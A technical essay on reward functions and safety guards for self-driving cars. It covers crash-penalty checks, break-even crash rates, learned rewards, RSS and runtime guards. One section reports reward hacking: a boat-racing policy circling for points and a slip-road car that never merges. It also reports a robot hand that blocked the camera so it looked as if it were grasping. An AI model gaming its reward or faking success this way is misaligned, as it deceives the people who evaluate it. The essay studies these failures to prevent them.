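A hint can also lead the car to abandon the goal completely. Suppose a robotaxi earns 100 points for each completed ride and a ride takes 25 minutes, so it averages 4 points a minute. To help it find passengers, the engineers add 5 points for every minute it spends near a busy station. The best policy is now to wait at the station all day. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses this kind of failure mathematically. In its main example, even a small reward for an intermediate step makes the best policy stay at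 that step, because going on to the goal commits it to a long stretch that earns little.

There is a safe way to give hints, called potential-based shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. The engineers assign each state $s$ a potential $\Phi(s)$, a rough guess at how promising it is, and pay the policy only for changes in potential:

$$F_t = \gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

When we discount these extra rewards and add them up over a drive, everything cancels except the potentials of the first and last states. If the potential is zero at the end of every drive, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$ whatever the policy does, so the extra rewards can't change which policy is best. With $\gamma = 1$, a robotaxi that gains 5 points on reaching the station loses them when it leaves, and it gains nothing by waiting.

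Knox and colleagues looked closely at eight of the 13 papers with shaping. None of the eight separated its hints from its true reward or discussed a guarantee of this kind.

### Eight checks and 19 papers

Knox and colleagues propose eight checks, the first of which is for unsafe shaping. They treat failing any of the first five as a fault in the reward, and failing any of the last three as a reason to look more closely. They applied some checks to all 19 papers and others only to ten that they studied in detail, often with help from the papers' authors.

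| Check | Sign of trouble | What the review found |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving instead of a result | Clear shaping in 13 of 19 papers |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two drives in the opposite order to almost everyone | 7 of 9 rewards preferred a crash to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | Driving is worth it at a crash rate that people would reject | None of 9 demanded safer driving than a drunk 16–17-year-old's |
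| Loopholes | Trained policies show unwanted behaviour that the reward encourages | No catastrophic case; one racing car always kept to the track centre |
| Missing attributes | Something people care about has no effect on the score | All 10 lacked at least one |
| Redundant attributes | Two terms count the same harm | No count given |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the trained policy looks right | All 8 whose authors described their process |
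| Incomplete description | The paper leaves out details such as the discount factor | 9 of 10 |

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared two cases. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. In the other, it never leaves its parking space. They could estimate both returns for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those nine gave a higher return to the drive that ended in a crash.

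One of the seven was a 2019 reward for driving through a roundabout in the CARLA simulator. It gave up to 5 points for every tenth of a second of driving and took away 10 for a collision, so a crash lost the car about as much as it could gain in a fifth of a second. By the review's estimate, a complete drive returned 1,225 points, a drive that crashed halfway returned about 600, and staying parked returned −50.

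These rewards come from published research, and the review provides no evidence about those used in deployed cars. One of the seven was for a racing video game, where a crash harms nobody. A bad reward can still produce a policy that does well in its designers' tests. Trial and error may hide the fault, because designers adjust the weights until the policy behaves well in their own simulator. The fault becomes dangerous when the reward is used for longer training or for roads where nobody has observed the resulting policy.

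### At what crash rate is driving worth it?

The third check turns a reward into a crash rate, which is much easier to judge than a list of weights. The idea is to find the success rate $p$ at which the reward is indifferent between setting out and staying parked:

$$p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}} = G_{\text{park}}$$

Each $G$ here is the undiscounted return of a whole drive. Suppose arriving returns 100 points, crashing halfway returns −900 and parking returns 0. Driving and parking have the same expected return when $100p = 900(1-p)$, which gives $p = 0.9$, or nine complete drives for every crash. On a 10 km route, the car covers 90 km on those nine drives and another 5 km before it crashes. Under this reward, a car that crashes once every 95 km therefore scores the same on average as one that stays parked.

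The general formula for a route of length $L$ is

$$\text{distance per crash} = L\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

With the other numbers unchanged, the answer moves almost in proportion to the crash penalty:

| Return of a drive that crashes halfway | Break-even success rate | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|
| −100 | 50% | 15 km |
| −900 | 90% | 95 km |
| −9,900 | 99% | 995 km |
| −99,900 | 99.9% | 9,995 km |
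| −9,999,900 | 99.999% | 999,995 km |

A reward of 100 points for arriving and a penalty of 900 for crashing would allow a crash every few days on a commute of 10 km each way. Limiting crashes to one per million kilometres requires a penalty about 100,000 times the reward.

The return for parking also matters. Many rewards penalize elapsed time, so a car that never moves collects penalties until the time limit. If parking returns −50 instead of 0, the break-even rate falls to 85% and the distance falls from 95 km to about 62 km. The time penalty therefore makes the car more tolerant of crashes, even though the crash penalty is unchanged.

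Only two of the nine rewards in the review scored parking higher than the crash, and even they did badly on this check. One, written for junctions with a blocked view, broke even at a crash every 0.11 km. The other, written for driving through crowds, was the strictest of the nine and broke even at about one crash per kilometre. Knox and colleagues estimate that, under this reward, a policy could crash 2,000 times as often as drunk 16–17-year-olds in the United States and still break even. The human crash rate is rough, because it is based on crashes reported to the police and assumes that alcohol raises the risk 37-fold. Leaving out unreported minor crashes makes the teenagers look safer than they are, but this is unlikely to explain a factor of 2,000.

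A break-even rate doesn't predict how often the trained policy will crash. If the car gives up little reward by avoiding a crash, avoiding it scores higher even under a lenient reward. The smaller trade-offs made during a drive therefore need the same check. In the earlier example of a van blocking a narrow street, pulling out at once earned 10 points, waiting earned 8 and a crash lost 1,000. With those numbers, pulling out scores higher on average than waiting as long as the crash risk is below about 0.2%, or one in 500. If an engineer would never accept that risk to save a few seconds, the reward contains an error.

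### Reward hacking in traffic

A policy is reward hacking when it scores well on the written reward by behaving in ways the reward's designers did not want. The best-known case that resembles driving comes from a boat-racing game. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a policy trained on the game's score learned to circle in a lagoon and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but the policy scored 20% more than human players on average.

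Errors in a driving reward can be less obvious. Suppose ten cars are travelling at 100 km/h on a motorway, an eleventh is waiting on the slip road, and engineers reward the average speed of all eleven. If the waiting car merges, everyone slows to 90 km/h and the average is 90. If it keeps waiting, the average is 1,000 divided by 11, or about 91. The reward is therefore highest when the car never leaves the slip road, although the engineers chose average speed because they wanted people to get home sooner.

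Pan and colleagues tested faults of this kind in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated tasks, including traffic control, and also scored each trained policy on the true objective. Some rewards gave the right terms the wrong weights, some measured the right aim in the wrong way, and the rest measured it over too small an area, such as a traffic reward that counted speed only near the merge.

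Five of the nine rewards produced policies that did badly on the true objective. In four cases, including the reward that counted speed near the merge, the behaviour changed abruptly as the models became more capable. A team that tests a reward on a small model may therefore miss a flaw that a larger model would exploit.

Researchers still use the traffic task. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) train a policy on a reward that includes speed, then evaluate it with a reward that includes commuting time instead. Following earlier work, they define reward hacking by comparison with a reference policy, such as one that already drives acceptably. Hacking has occurred if training on the written reward gives the new policy a lower true return than the reference policy.

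Their defence is to distrust the written reward by a set amount. They assume only that the written and true rewards have a correlation of $r$ in the situations the reference policy encounters, and they train the policy for the worst true reward that fits this assumption. The problem reduces to maximising

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathbb{E}_\pi[R]^2}$$

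where $R$ is the written reward, rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy, and $\chi^2$ measures how far the new policy's mix of situations and actions departs from the reference policy's. When $r$ is 0.9, the second term has about half the weight of the first. When $r$ is 0.3, the value used for the traffic task, it has more than three times the weight, so the policy needs a much larger gain in written reward to justify leaving familiar territory.

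This raised the worst-case return in the experiments, and performance on the true objective stayed competitive with other methods. The main difficulty is choosing $r$, because nobody can measure the correlation with a true reward that hasn't been written down. The defence also offers little guidance in road conditions that are new to both policies, because it works by keeping the learned policy close to situations the reference policy has already encountered.

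### Learning the reward from examples

Since hand-written rewards go wrong in so many ways, some teams train a model to score the driving. In *DriveReward*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) at Tsinghua University and Xiaomi built a vision-language model, which takes both images and text. It receives a picture from the front camera, the car's speed and acceleration, an instruction such as "turn left" and a proposed path. It explains what is good or bad about the path and scores it on seven measures, including collisions, progress and legality.

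Recorded human driving contains few mistakes, so the team added faulty paths to the training data. A simulator and fixed rules supplied most of the labels. A larger general-purpose model scored legality, with 0 for running a red light, 0.5 for crossing a solid line and 1 otherwise.

On about 5,000 test cases, the finished model judged collisions correctly 80.6% of the time, compared with 64.2% for the best general-purpose model tested without special training. The remaining errors do more damage in a reward than they would in an ordinary classifier, because a policy trained on the model's scores moves towards whatever scores well, including dangerous paths that the model wrongly scores as safe. The model reached 97.6% on legality, though this seems to measure agreement with the larger model that supplied the labels more than agreement with traffic law.

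Fine-tuning three driving systems with the model raised their overall scores on a 100-point benchmark by between 1.2 and 1.6 points. Their collision scores rose by at most one point, and one system's did not rise. Chen and colleagues describe the results as comparable to those from rule-based rewards. The model is more practical because it needs only a camera image, whereas the rules need exact positions for the road and everything on it.

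Scoring behavior from a camera view can reward a policy for only appearing to succeed. Dharna and colleagues describe a 2017 experiment in which people watched video clips of a robot hand and chose the ones where it seemed closer to grasping an object. The policy learned to place the hand between the camera and the object, which made it look as if the hand was grasping the object. A model that scores driving from the front camera could similarly miss a cyclist hidden behind a van.

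Engineers can run nearly all of Knox and colleagues' checks on a learned reward too. They can compare the score it gives a drive that ends in a crash with the score it gives a car that stays parked. But they can't look up the crash penalty in a formula, so they have to repeat the test across many kinds of scene.

### Taking away the collision penalty

In *DriveVLM-RL*, Huang, Sheng and colleagues (2026) asked whether a policy could learn to avoid crashes without an explicit penalty for them. They argue that an ordinary collision penalty teaches a policy about danger only after it has crashed. Simple distance measures don't solve this, because a pedestrian standing on the pavement and one stepping into the road may be equally far from the car.

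This reward uses vision-language models to identify danger. One model continuously compares an overhead view of the scene with written descriptions of safe and unsafe driving, and the reward rises as the view becomes more like the safe description. When a simple detector detects a possible danger, a larger model examines several frames and describes the risk. The system combines these judgements with information about the car's motion.

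Vision-language models typically take between half a second and two seconds to respond, which is far too slow to control a car. Huang and colleagues therefore use them only while training the driving policy.

In the CARLA simulator, the policy's collisions were much less severe than those of the strongest comparable method (1.75 km/h against 10.09 km/h). When the team then removed the explicit collision penalty, the collision rate stayed low, and the policy hit pedestrians and other vulnerable road users less often than any other method in the comparison.

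The experiment shows that warnings about danger can largely replace a crash penalty, at least in a simulator. The vision-language models still lowered the score when a crash looked likely, so the experiment doesn't show that a policy can learn safety from a reward that ignores it. In Knox and colleagues' terms, these warnings are a form of shaping, and they aren't guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. If the models overlook a kind of danger, a reward without a collision penalty has no other term that directly penalizes the resulting crash. For a car that will carry passengers, it makes more sense to use the warnings alongside the penalty.

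### Many rewards in one policy

Engineers can train a policy on many sets of reward weights instead of choosing one set before training. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) does this in self-play. At the start of each drive, every car that the policy controls gets its own random values for twelve reward settings, including a collision weight between 0 and 3. The policy receives these values as input, so it learns to drive recklessly when the collision weight is low and carefully when it is high.

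This lets the policy train among drivers with different styles, which should make it less dependent on traffic that always gives way. It also lets engineers choose the driving style after training. Rowe and colleagues then set the collision weight to its maximum of 3. As in OPTED, reinforcement learning trains only a teacher policy, which then corrects a camera-based one.

Varying the weights doesn't ensure that any of them is right. At the careful setting, reaching the goal earns 1 point and a crash at 10 metres per second loses 4. If we leave out the smaller terms and assume that the simulator penalises each crash once, the expected reward for driving is zero at a success rate of 80%. On a 200-metre drive, that rate means one crash every 0.9 km. On Knox and colleagues' third check, this 2026 reward for a careful driver is about as lenient as the strictest reward in their review.

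The policy was nevertheless more cautious than a version of the same model trained to copy human drivers. In tests on reconstructed real scenes, the policy's average collision speed was 1.95 metres per second, compared with 5.27 for the copying model. It also scored slightly better overall, at 38.5 compared with 35.7.

### Does a heavy crash penalty teach the car not to move?

People who defend a low crash penalty usually argue that a high one would stop the policy from learning to drive, and the argument has some merit. If arriving returns 100 and crashing returns −900, a new policy that crashes on half its drives and arrives on the rest has an expected return of −400. Staying parked returns 0, so training may push the policy towards never driving, in which case it gathers no experience and never improves.

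Knox and colleagues reply that the policy is right to stay parked, because a car that crashes on half its drives shouldn't be on the road. The difficulty is in how the policy learns, and engineers can address it there without changing the reward's standard for acceptable driving. For example, they can start with a policy that already drives fairly well, perhaps from imitation learning. If it arrives on 95% of its drives, its expected return is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 900 = 50, so driving has a higher expected return than parking from the start.

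They also suggest raising the penalty in stages. If a crash returns only −50 at first, a policy that crashes half the time has an expected return of 25 points from driving, so it is still rewarded for practising. As it improves, the engineers increase the penalty until it reaches its true value. The lower penalty is a temporary form of shaping, and the final reward is the one they intended. Simulated crashes hurt nobody, so starting with a lower penalty does no harm as long as training continues at the full penalty for long enough to remove any bad habits learned earlier.

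A policy that has learned to drive can still be too cautious. Rowe and colleagues found that their policy often got stuck in the hardest test scenes, where other cars behave aggressively, because it kept giving way. It scored 21.6 in those scenes, against 32.5 for the model that copied human drivers. They attribute much of that model's advantage to its fast driving, which happened to carry it clear of cars trying to hit it.

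It is better to remedy this by penalising delay and obstruction properly than by lowering the crash penalty, which would make the policy more willing to take risks everywhere. A car that stops in a live motorway lane is also in danger, so its return should be well below that of a car that never left home. Knox and colleagues made the same distinction when they checked a reward for motorway driving, where they counted "parking" as not sending the car out at all. Increasing a flat crash penalty also doesn't help once a crash is unavoidable, because the policy loses the same number of points whether it brakes or not.

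## Setting fixed safety limits, and where they stop helping

A reward function penalises dangerous driving but doesn't prevent it. Developers therefore often add fixed limits, such as a minimum gap to the car in front, and a runtime guard, which is a separate check in the car that can reject or replace the policy's proposed manoeuvre. Both help only while the car still has a safe manoeuvre available. How long that lasts depends mostly on the car's speed, its brakes and what is around it.

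### A pedestrian ten metres ahead

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. The car takes 0.3 seconds to detect her and apply the brakes, then slows at 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. If $v$ is the car's speed, $\rho$ its reaction time and $a$ its braking rate, it stops in

$$d_{\text{stop}} = v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 30 mph (13.4 m/s), the car covers 4.0 metres before the brakes act and 11.2 metres while braking, or about 15 metres in all. If the pedestrian is only $d$ metres ahead, the car hits her at

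$$v_{\text{hit}} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2a(d - v\rho)}$$

With $d$ = 10 metres, that is 9.2 m/s, or about 20 mph.

| Speed when she appears | Stopping distance | Speed at impact, 10 m ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 20 mph | 7.7 m | No impact |
| 25 mph | 11.2 m | 9.6 mph |
| 30 mph | 15.3 m | 20.5 mph |
| 40 mph | 25.3 m | 35.1 mph |

The impact speeds rise so steeply because each metre of braking removes the same amount of $v^2$, not the same amount of speed, so a car loses much of its speed in the last few metres. A car travelling at 30 mph needs only about 5 more metres to stop in time, but hits her at two-thirds of that speed.

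Even if the car reacted instantly at 30 mph, it would still hit her at about 10 mph. Slowing to 25 mph beforehand would reduce the impact speed almost as much. At 20 mph, the car stops more than two metres short of her, so the question of whether to swerve does not arise. But if a wet road halves the braking rate, a car travelling at 20 mph hits her at about 10 mph.

Whether a dilemma arises therefore often depends on the speed chosen a few seconds earlier. The tram and tunnel stories begin after that choice. A developer can address the choice in advance by limiting the car's speed wherever something could hide a person. With these brakes, the car can stop within 10 metres from speeds up to about 23 mph.

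### When a crash becomes inevitable

In robotics, an inevitable collision state is one from which a collision eventually occurs whatever trajectory the robot follows (Fraichard and Asama, 2004, *Inevitable collision states*). The definition accounts for how both the robot and the obstacles move. A collision is unavoidable once the car has entered such a state.

If a car can only brake, a collision is inevitable once the obstacle is closer than the stopping distance. The roboticist Steven LaValle shows in *The region of inevitable collision* that the region of such states grows with the square of the speed. At very low speeds, it is hardly bigger than the obstacle itself.

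Steering makes the region smaller. In the pedestrian example, the car has about 0.45 seconds left after it reacts. If its tyres can also accelerate it sideways at 8 m/s², it can move about 0.8 metres in that time, enough to miss someone at the edge of its path but not someone in the middle.

Steering matters more on faster roads, because the distance needed to swerve grows in proportion to speed, while braking distance grows with the square of speed. At 60 mph, with the same tyres and reaction time, the car needs 53 metres to stop but only 27 metres to move two metres sideways. The real swerving distance is longer because steering takes time to act. If an obstacle appears between 27 and 53 metres ahead, the car can avoid a crash only if the next lane is clear.

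In traffic, a car can't work out exactly which states make a collision inevitable. LaValle knew of no practical way, and the abstract of *Safe Motion using Viability Kernels* describes most approximations as either too conservative or without proper guarantees. The problem is easier after a crash. *Evaluation of automated driving system safety metrics with logged vehicle trajectory data* (2024) takes the recorded movements of the other vehicles and searches for any path the tested car could have taken between them from a given moment. If none exists, the collision was already unavoidable at that moment. The method assumes that the other drivers would not have reacted to the car over a short period, and it uses their future movements, which the car could not have known.

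Failing to find an escape also doesn't prove that none exists. Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy to dodge oncoming race cars in simulation and tested it on a one-tenth-scale car. The policy avoided six of ten head-on collisions, compared with one of ten for a conventional planner that recalculated its path as it drove. Ten trials at 1 m/s are a small test, but at least some of the crashes the planner failed to avoid were evidently avoidable.

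### The minimum gap in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Since a car can't compute every inevitable state, a developer can instead require it to stay well away from the common ones. The best-known set of such rules is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. For a car following another in the same lane, RSS sets the minimum gap at

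$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \frac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}}\right]_+$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and $\rho$ is the rear car's response time. The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it responds, assuming it speeds up at $a_{\text{accel}}$ during that time. The third term is its braking distance if it then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$, the least braking the rule permits. The last term is the distance the front car covers if it brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$, the hardest braking assumed for it. The plus sign means a negative result counts as zero.

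Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) and the rear car takes 0.3 seconds to respond when the front car brakes. The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² until it responds, then brakes at 6 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The minimum gap is then 9 + 0.09 + 78.03 − 56.25 = 30.87 metres, or about one second of travel. A driver who took a full second to respond would need about 60 metres.

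When the gap falls below the minimum, the rear car must, after its response time, brake at 6 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Because the minimum allows for the worst permitted behaviour by both cars, the rear car always brakes in time. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use this in a moment-by-moment proof that a car obeying the rule never hits the car in front, as long as their assumptions hold. They extend the approach to lane changes, junctions and pedestrians. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) later applied formal verification to the distance rules for cars in one lane driving in the same direction or towards each other.

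RSS is meant to ensure that the car won't cause a crash and will compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. It can't rule out every crash, because a car in the middle of a busy motorway has no action that guarantees other vehicles won't hit it. RSS is useful for assigning responsibility, but it can permit serious harm. It allows a car to assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle won't dart into the road. The car in the opening example could therefore comply with RSS at 30 mph and still hit the pedestrian at 20 mph. To prevent that crash, a developer would need to make the car pass the van more slowly than RSS may require.

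### How a runtime guard checks a path

A runtime guard checks each action the policy proposes against many rules like the following distance, several times a second. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) describes this check in general terms. The guard calculates every state the car could reach after the proposed action, allowing for uncertainty. It then checks whether every one of those states is safe and leaves at least one safe action for the next step.

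Suppose the policy proposes pulling out around the van while a cyclist approaches. The guard works out everywhere the cyclist could be over the next few seconds. It then tests a plan in which the car pulls out for one step, then brakes to a stop. If the car would stay clear of the cyclist throughout, the guard allows the first step. It repeats the test at the next step, and if the new proposal fails, the car carries out the braking plan that the guard has already checked. The guard therefore only has to verify that the car can abandon the manoeuvre safely at each step, rather than verify the whole manoeuvre in advance.

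Krasowski and colleagues distinguish three ways of intervening:

- Replacement swaps an unsafe action for a safe one, often from a simple fallback controller.
- Projection finds the safe action closest to what the policy proposed.
- Masking lets the policy choose only from the safe actions in the first place.

In their experiments on balancing a pendulum and stabilising a small drone, all three methods kept the system safe, and replacement performed best on average. Penalising the policy during training each time the guard intervened improved performance further. Neither task involves other road users, so the ranking may not carry over to cars. When a situation is complex and time is short, they consider a prepared fallback the only feasible kind of replacement, because the guard can't calculate the whole set of safe actions quickly enough.

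#### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's onboard validation layer is the best-known guard in a commercial fleet. Waymo says the layer checks every path the Driver proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The layer can do this because the Driver produces an explicit description of nearby objects and the road as well as a path. If a network produced only steering commands, a guard would have to build that description itself.

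Waymo describes the layer as a separate AI-based system that uses techniques such as reinforcement learning, so a mathematical proof of the kind available for RSS probably doesn't cover all of it. According to Waymo's December 2025 post, the part of its foundation model that generates the car's paths also generates signals for validating them, so the layer isn't fully separate from the Driver. Waymo doesn't explain in either post what the car does when the layer rejects a path.

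### The case for a single network

Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, and Tesla both use end-to-end learning, in which one large network turns sensor data into driving decisions. Their engineers doubt that written rules make such a network safer. Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argues in Sequoia Capital's *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0* that hybrids of rules and learning can "get the worst of both worlds or just add cost and complexity." In a July 2026 Reuters report by Norihiko Shirouzu, his colleague Vijay Badrinarayanan said that the safety logic of a pre-programmed system "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers didn't predict. He said human drivers stay safe in such situations by adapting conservatively.

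Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, said in the talk *A Peek into Tesla’s Autonomous Future* (2025) that "codifying human values is really difficult", which makes a reward hard to write. He gave the example of a car that briefly uses an empty oncoming lane to avoid a puddle. Engineers would struggle to decide how heavily to penalise driving through the puddle or entering the oncoming lane, but anyone who saw that the road ahead was clear would go round. "Self-driving cars are constantly subject to mini-trolley problems," he wrote in a post quoted in Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. He proposes learning the values from human driving.

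The puddle example is a good argument against hand-written trade-offs, but a weaker one against a guard. A rule banning the oncoming lane would block a sensible manoeuvre, but a guard that checks only whether the car can return to its lane before any oncoming vehicle could reach it would allow the manoeuvre on a clear road and reject it before a blind bend. Human driving data is also least informative about emergencies, which are rare in recordings and give drivers little time to express their values.

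In reply, Waymo vice president Srikanth Thirumalai said that end-to-end networks alone had fallen short of the safety standard the company needs for a fleet of its size, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*. Waymo has tried such systems and has driven more than 200 million driverless miles, so its view deserves weight. As Axios points out, though, the standards Waymo recommends also favour the company with the longest record, and Waymo has not published the comparison behind the statement.

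The companies' approaches are more similar than their slogans make them sound. Waymo also trains large networks end to end, and Wayve's network produces a safety map of the surrounding traffic and identifies safe paths. Kendall agrees that more data alone won't make a system safe and that the architecture has to be "safe by design". They disagree about whether a separate system should be able to veto the network's choice. Wayve's passenger rides in London, which IoT Insider reports are booked through Uber, can't yet settle this because each car has a trained supervising driver, who is an additional safeguard. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that he wouldn't call either technology safer than the other.

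### Where guards go wrong

A guard can only check a path against the data it receives from the car's sensors. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the guard can approve a path that hits her. If they detect her half a second late at 30 mph, the car has travelled another 6.7 metres, and the guard uses the wrong distance even if its calculation is otherwise correct.

The benefit of a guard therefore depends on how often it makes the same mistakes as the policy. Suppose a policy proposes a dangerous path once every 100,000 miles. If the guard catches 99% of these, one gets through every 10 million miles. But if half the dangerous paths come from perception errors that the guard shares, it misses all of those, and one gets through about every 200,000 miles. Improving the guard's rules hardly changes this figure. For a similar reason, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose that at least two independent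 sensing systems detect every object.

Waymo's freeway closures may be an example. If a car failed to recognise the construction zone, a guard that relied on the same description of the road could not have enforced the closure. Waymo hasn't said what its validation layer did in these events.

#### Assumptions that other drivers break

Every guard relies on some assumption about what other people will do. The RSS proof holds only if the car in front brakes no harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$.

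The assumption can fail even if the front car doesn't brake. Suppose the front car swerves at the last moment and reveals a stationary car 31 metres ahead, the full RSS gap calculated above. Travelling at 30 m/s, the following car would hit the stationary car at about 52 mph even if it braked at 8 m/s², unless it could swerve too. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues discuss such cases and conclude that nobody may be clearly responsible. The following car could reasonably rely on the driver in front to keep a safe distance, and the driver in front wasn't involved in the crash.

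#### Too much caution

Developers could protect the car from such surprises by designing for the worst case, but the car would then hardly be able to drive. If the guard assumed that the car in front could stop instantly, the minimum gap in the example would rise from 31 to 87 metres. On a busy motorway, other drivers would keep moving into that gap, and the car would keep braking to restore it. Sudden braking also endangers the driver behind.

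In towns, the difficulty grows the further ahead the guard predicts. A pedestrian who can run at 3 m/s in any direction could be anywhere within 3 metres after one second and within 12 metres after four, which covers most streets from wall to wall. Fraichard explains in the magazine *ERCIM News* that such worst-case predictions eventually fill all the available space, leaving no safe path. Predictions based on probability avoid this, but they can only reduce the risk of a collision, not rule it out.

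In *Probabilistic Collision State Checker for Crowded Environments*, Althoff, Althoff and colleagues describe the same problem for robots in crowds. A robot that avoided every state from which a collision might be inevitable stopped and waited too often, so they let it proceed when its estimated chance of collision was low enough. Someone still has to choose the acceptable chance, as with the crash penalty in a reward.

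### When no manoeuvre passes the check

All three ways of intervening need at least one safe action. Replacement selects one, projection finds the nearest one, and masking leaves the policy only safe actions to choose from. Krasowski and colleagues prove that a safe action will always be available, provided that the car starts in a state the guard has verified and the guard's model covers everything that can happen. A pedestrian who appears 10 metres ahead of a car at 30 mph can create a situation outside that model. Every option then fails the safety check, which can't rank unsafe actions, so the guard needs a second rule to choose among them.

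The simplest rule is to brake as hard as possible and stay in the lane. RSS comes close to this. It requires an evasive manoeuvre only when the car can make one within the model's acceleration limits and without breaching its duties to everyone else nearby. Otherwise, the ordinary duty to brake still applies. Braking in lane doesn't require the car to identify who is in the road or estimate how badly each person might be hurt. The drawback is that the car hits the pedestrian at 20 mph even if it could have steered into an empty parked car.

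Fraichard prefers a weaker guarantee that the car can keep, called passive safety, under which the car is at rest whenever a collision happens. To meet it, the car has to limit its speed well before any collision. If people may appear 10 metres ahead, the car in the example must already be travelling at 23 mph or less. Passive safety only ensures that the car has stopped, and a stationary car can still be hit by a lorry.

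Other rules favour some potential victims over others, sometimes implicitly. Sivashangaran and colleagues mention an earlier planner that gives extra protection to the area around the driver's seat once it calculates that a crash is inevitable. That may be reasonable when two cars are about to collide, but it needs a much stronger justification when it means hitting a pedestrian instead.

A rule that minimises expected harm would count everyone at risk. Suppose braking in lane carries a 10% chance of seriously injuring the pedestrian, while steering into the parked van carries a 2% chance of seriously injuring the passenger. The rule favours steering. Now suppose someone may be standing beside the van and, if so, would have a 40% chance of serious injury if the car steered. If the probability that someone is there exceeds 20%, the expected number of serious injuries from steering exceeds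 that from braking, and the rule favours braking. The car has to estimate that probability within a few tenths of a second, in a situation it did not anticipate.

Developers could also let the policy's own proposal through when no action is safe. But a policy trained under a strict guard has never been in such a state, because the guard is designed to keep it out, so it would be choosing without any experience of those conditions.

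False alarms are a further reason to prefer braking. Practical guards tend to be conservative, so some will fail to find a safe manoeuvre when one exists, and the second rule will then run when no crash was coming. Braking in lane would usually cause an unpleasant jolt and some risk of being hit from behind, while steering into the least harmful object would cause an unnecessary collision. Developers should therefore require much stronger evidence for any response other than braking, and accept that the car will sometimes brake when swerving would have done less harm.

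## What a learned policy does when every option ends in a crash

Engineers can check that a car follows a rule such as "brake hard and stay in the lane". Predicting what a learned policy will do in an unavoidable collision is much harder, because the policy has trained on few such situations and the reward may differ little from one crash to another.

### Too few crashes to learn from

During training, an algorithm uses a batch of drives to estimate which small changes to the policy would raise its return. Rare events make this estimate very noisy. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider the case where only a tiny share of the data bears on safety. If that share is one in a million, the variance of the estimate is at least a million times what it would be if the algorithm could use only the relevant data. The calculation makes the idealised assumption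 that ordinary driving adds noise and no information about safety, but most of a drive does teach a policy very little about crashing.

Training on crashes alone wouldn't fix this. Liu and Feng point out that the policy also needs near misses, because it has to learn what separates the two. An unavoidable collision has no near miss to compare it with, so the useful comparison is between a severe crash and a milder one from the same starting point. A real car can try only one manoeuvre from each starting point. A simulator can return to the same moment and try every manoeuvre, but only if that moment comes up in training, which happens less often as the policy gets better at driving.

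Li and Okhrin met this problem in *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025) when they trained a policy on recorded street scenes from Waymo's public dataset. Their measure of risk was close to zero almost all the time, with occasional spikes. Their algorithm learns by replaying stored moments from earlier drives, and choosing them uniformly at random would hardly ever select a spike. They therefore replayed a moment more often when the networks' predictions for it had been less accurate. At the strongest setting, a moment with 50 times the usual error is replayed 50 times as often. This helps the policy learn more from the rare examples, but it can't add situations that the data lacks.

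A further problem is that the second network, which many algorithms train to predict the return, learns largely from its own predictions. Its target for one moment is the reward just received plus its prediction for the next moment. *ScenePilot* (2026), a system that generates dangerous test scenarios, uses such a network to predict collisions. Nearly every frame contains no collision, so the network has little to learn from except its next prediction. Its risk estimates then drift for earlier frames, when the car could still do something about the crash. *ScenePilot* adds potential-based shaping, the safe kind of hint, to give the network more to learn from.

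### What a crash costs in the reward

Most training drives end at the moment of impact, and this changes the score even if the reward contains no crash penalty. The target for the prediction network is usually

$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\,(1-c_t)\,V(s_{t+1})$$

where $V$ is the predicted return from the next state and $c_t$ is 1 if the car has just crashed and 0 otherwise. A crash therefore wipes out everything the car would have earned later. If a car earns 1 point per step and $\gamma$ is 0.99, its future is worth about 100 points, and it loses all of them.

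Ending a training episode at a crash cuts off all future reward, which Honda, Kada and Hosogaya (2026), in *ReBound*, call a hidden collision penalty. Their one-tenth-scale cars could back away from a wall and carry on within seconds, so ending the episode there made no sense. When training counted the rewards earned after recovery, the cars learned to drive faster. Sivashangaran and colleagues use the hidden penalty on purpose. Their collision-avoidance policy has no explicit crash penalty, so only the loss of future reward discourages a crash.

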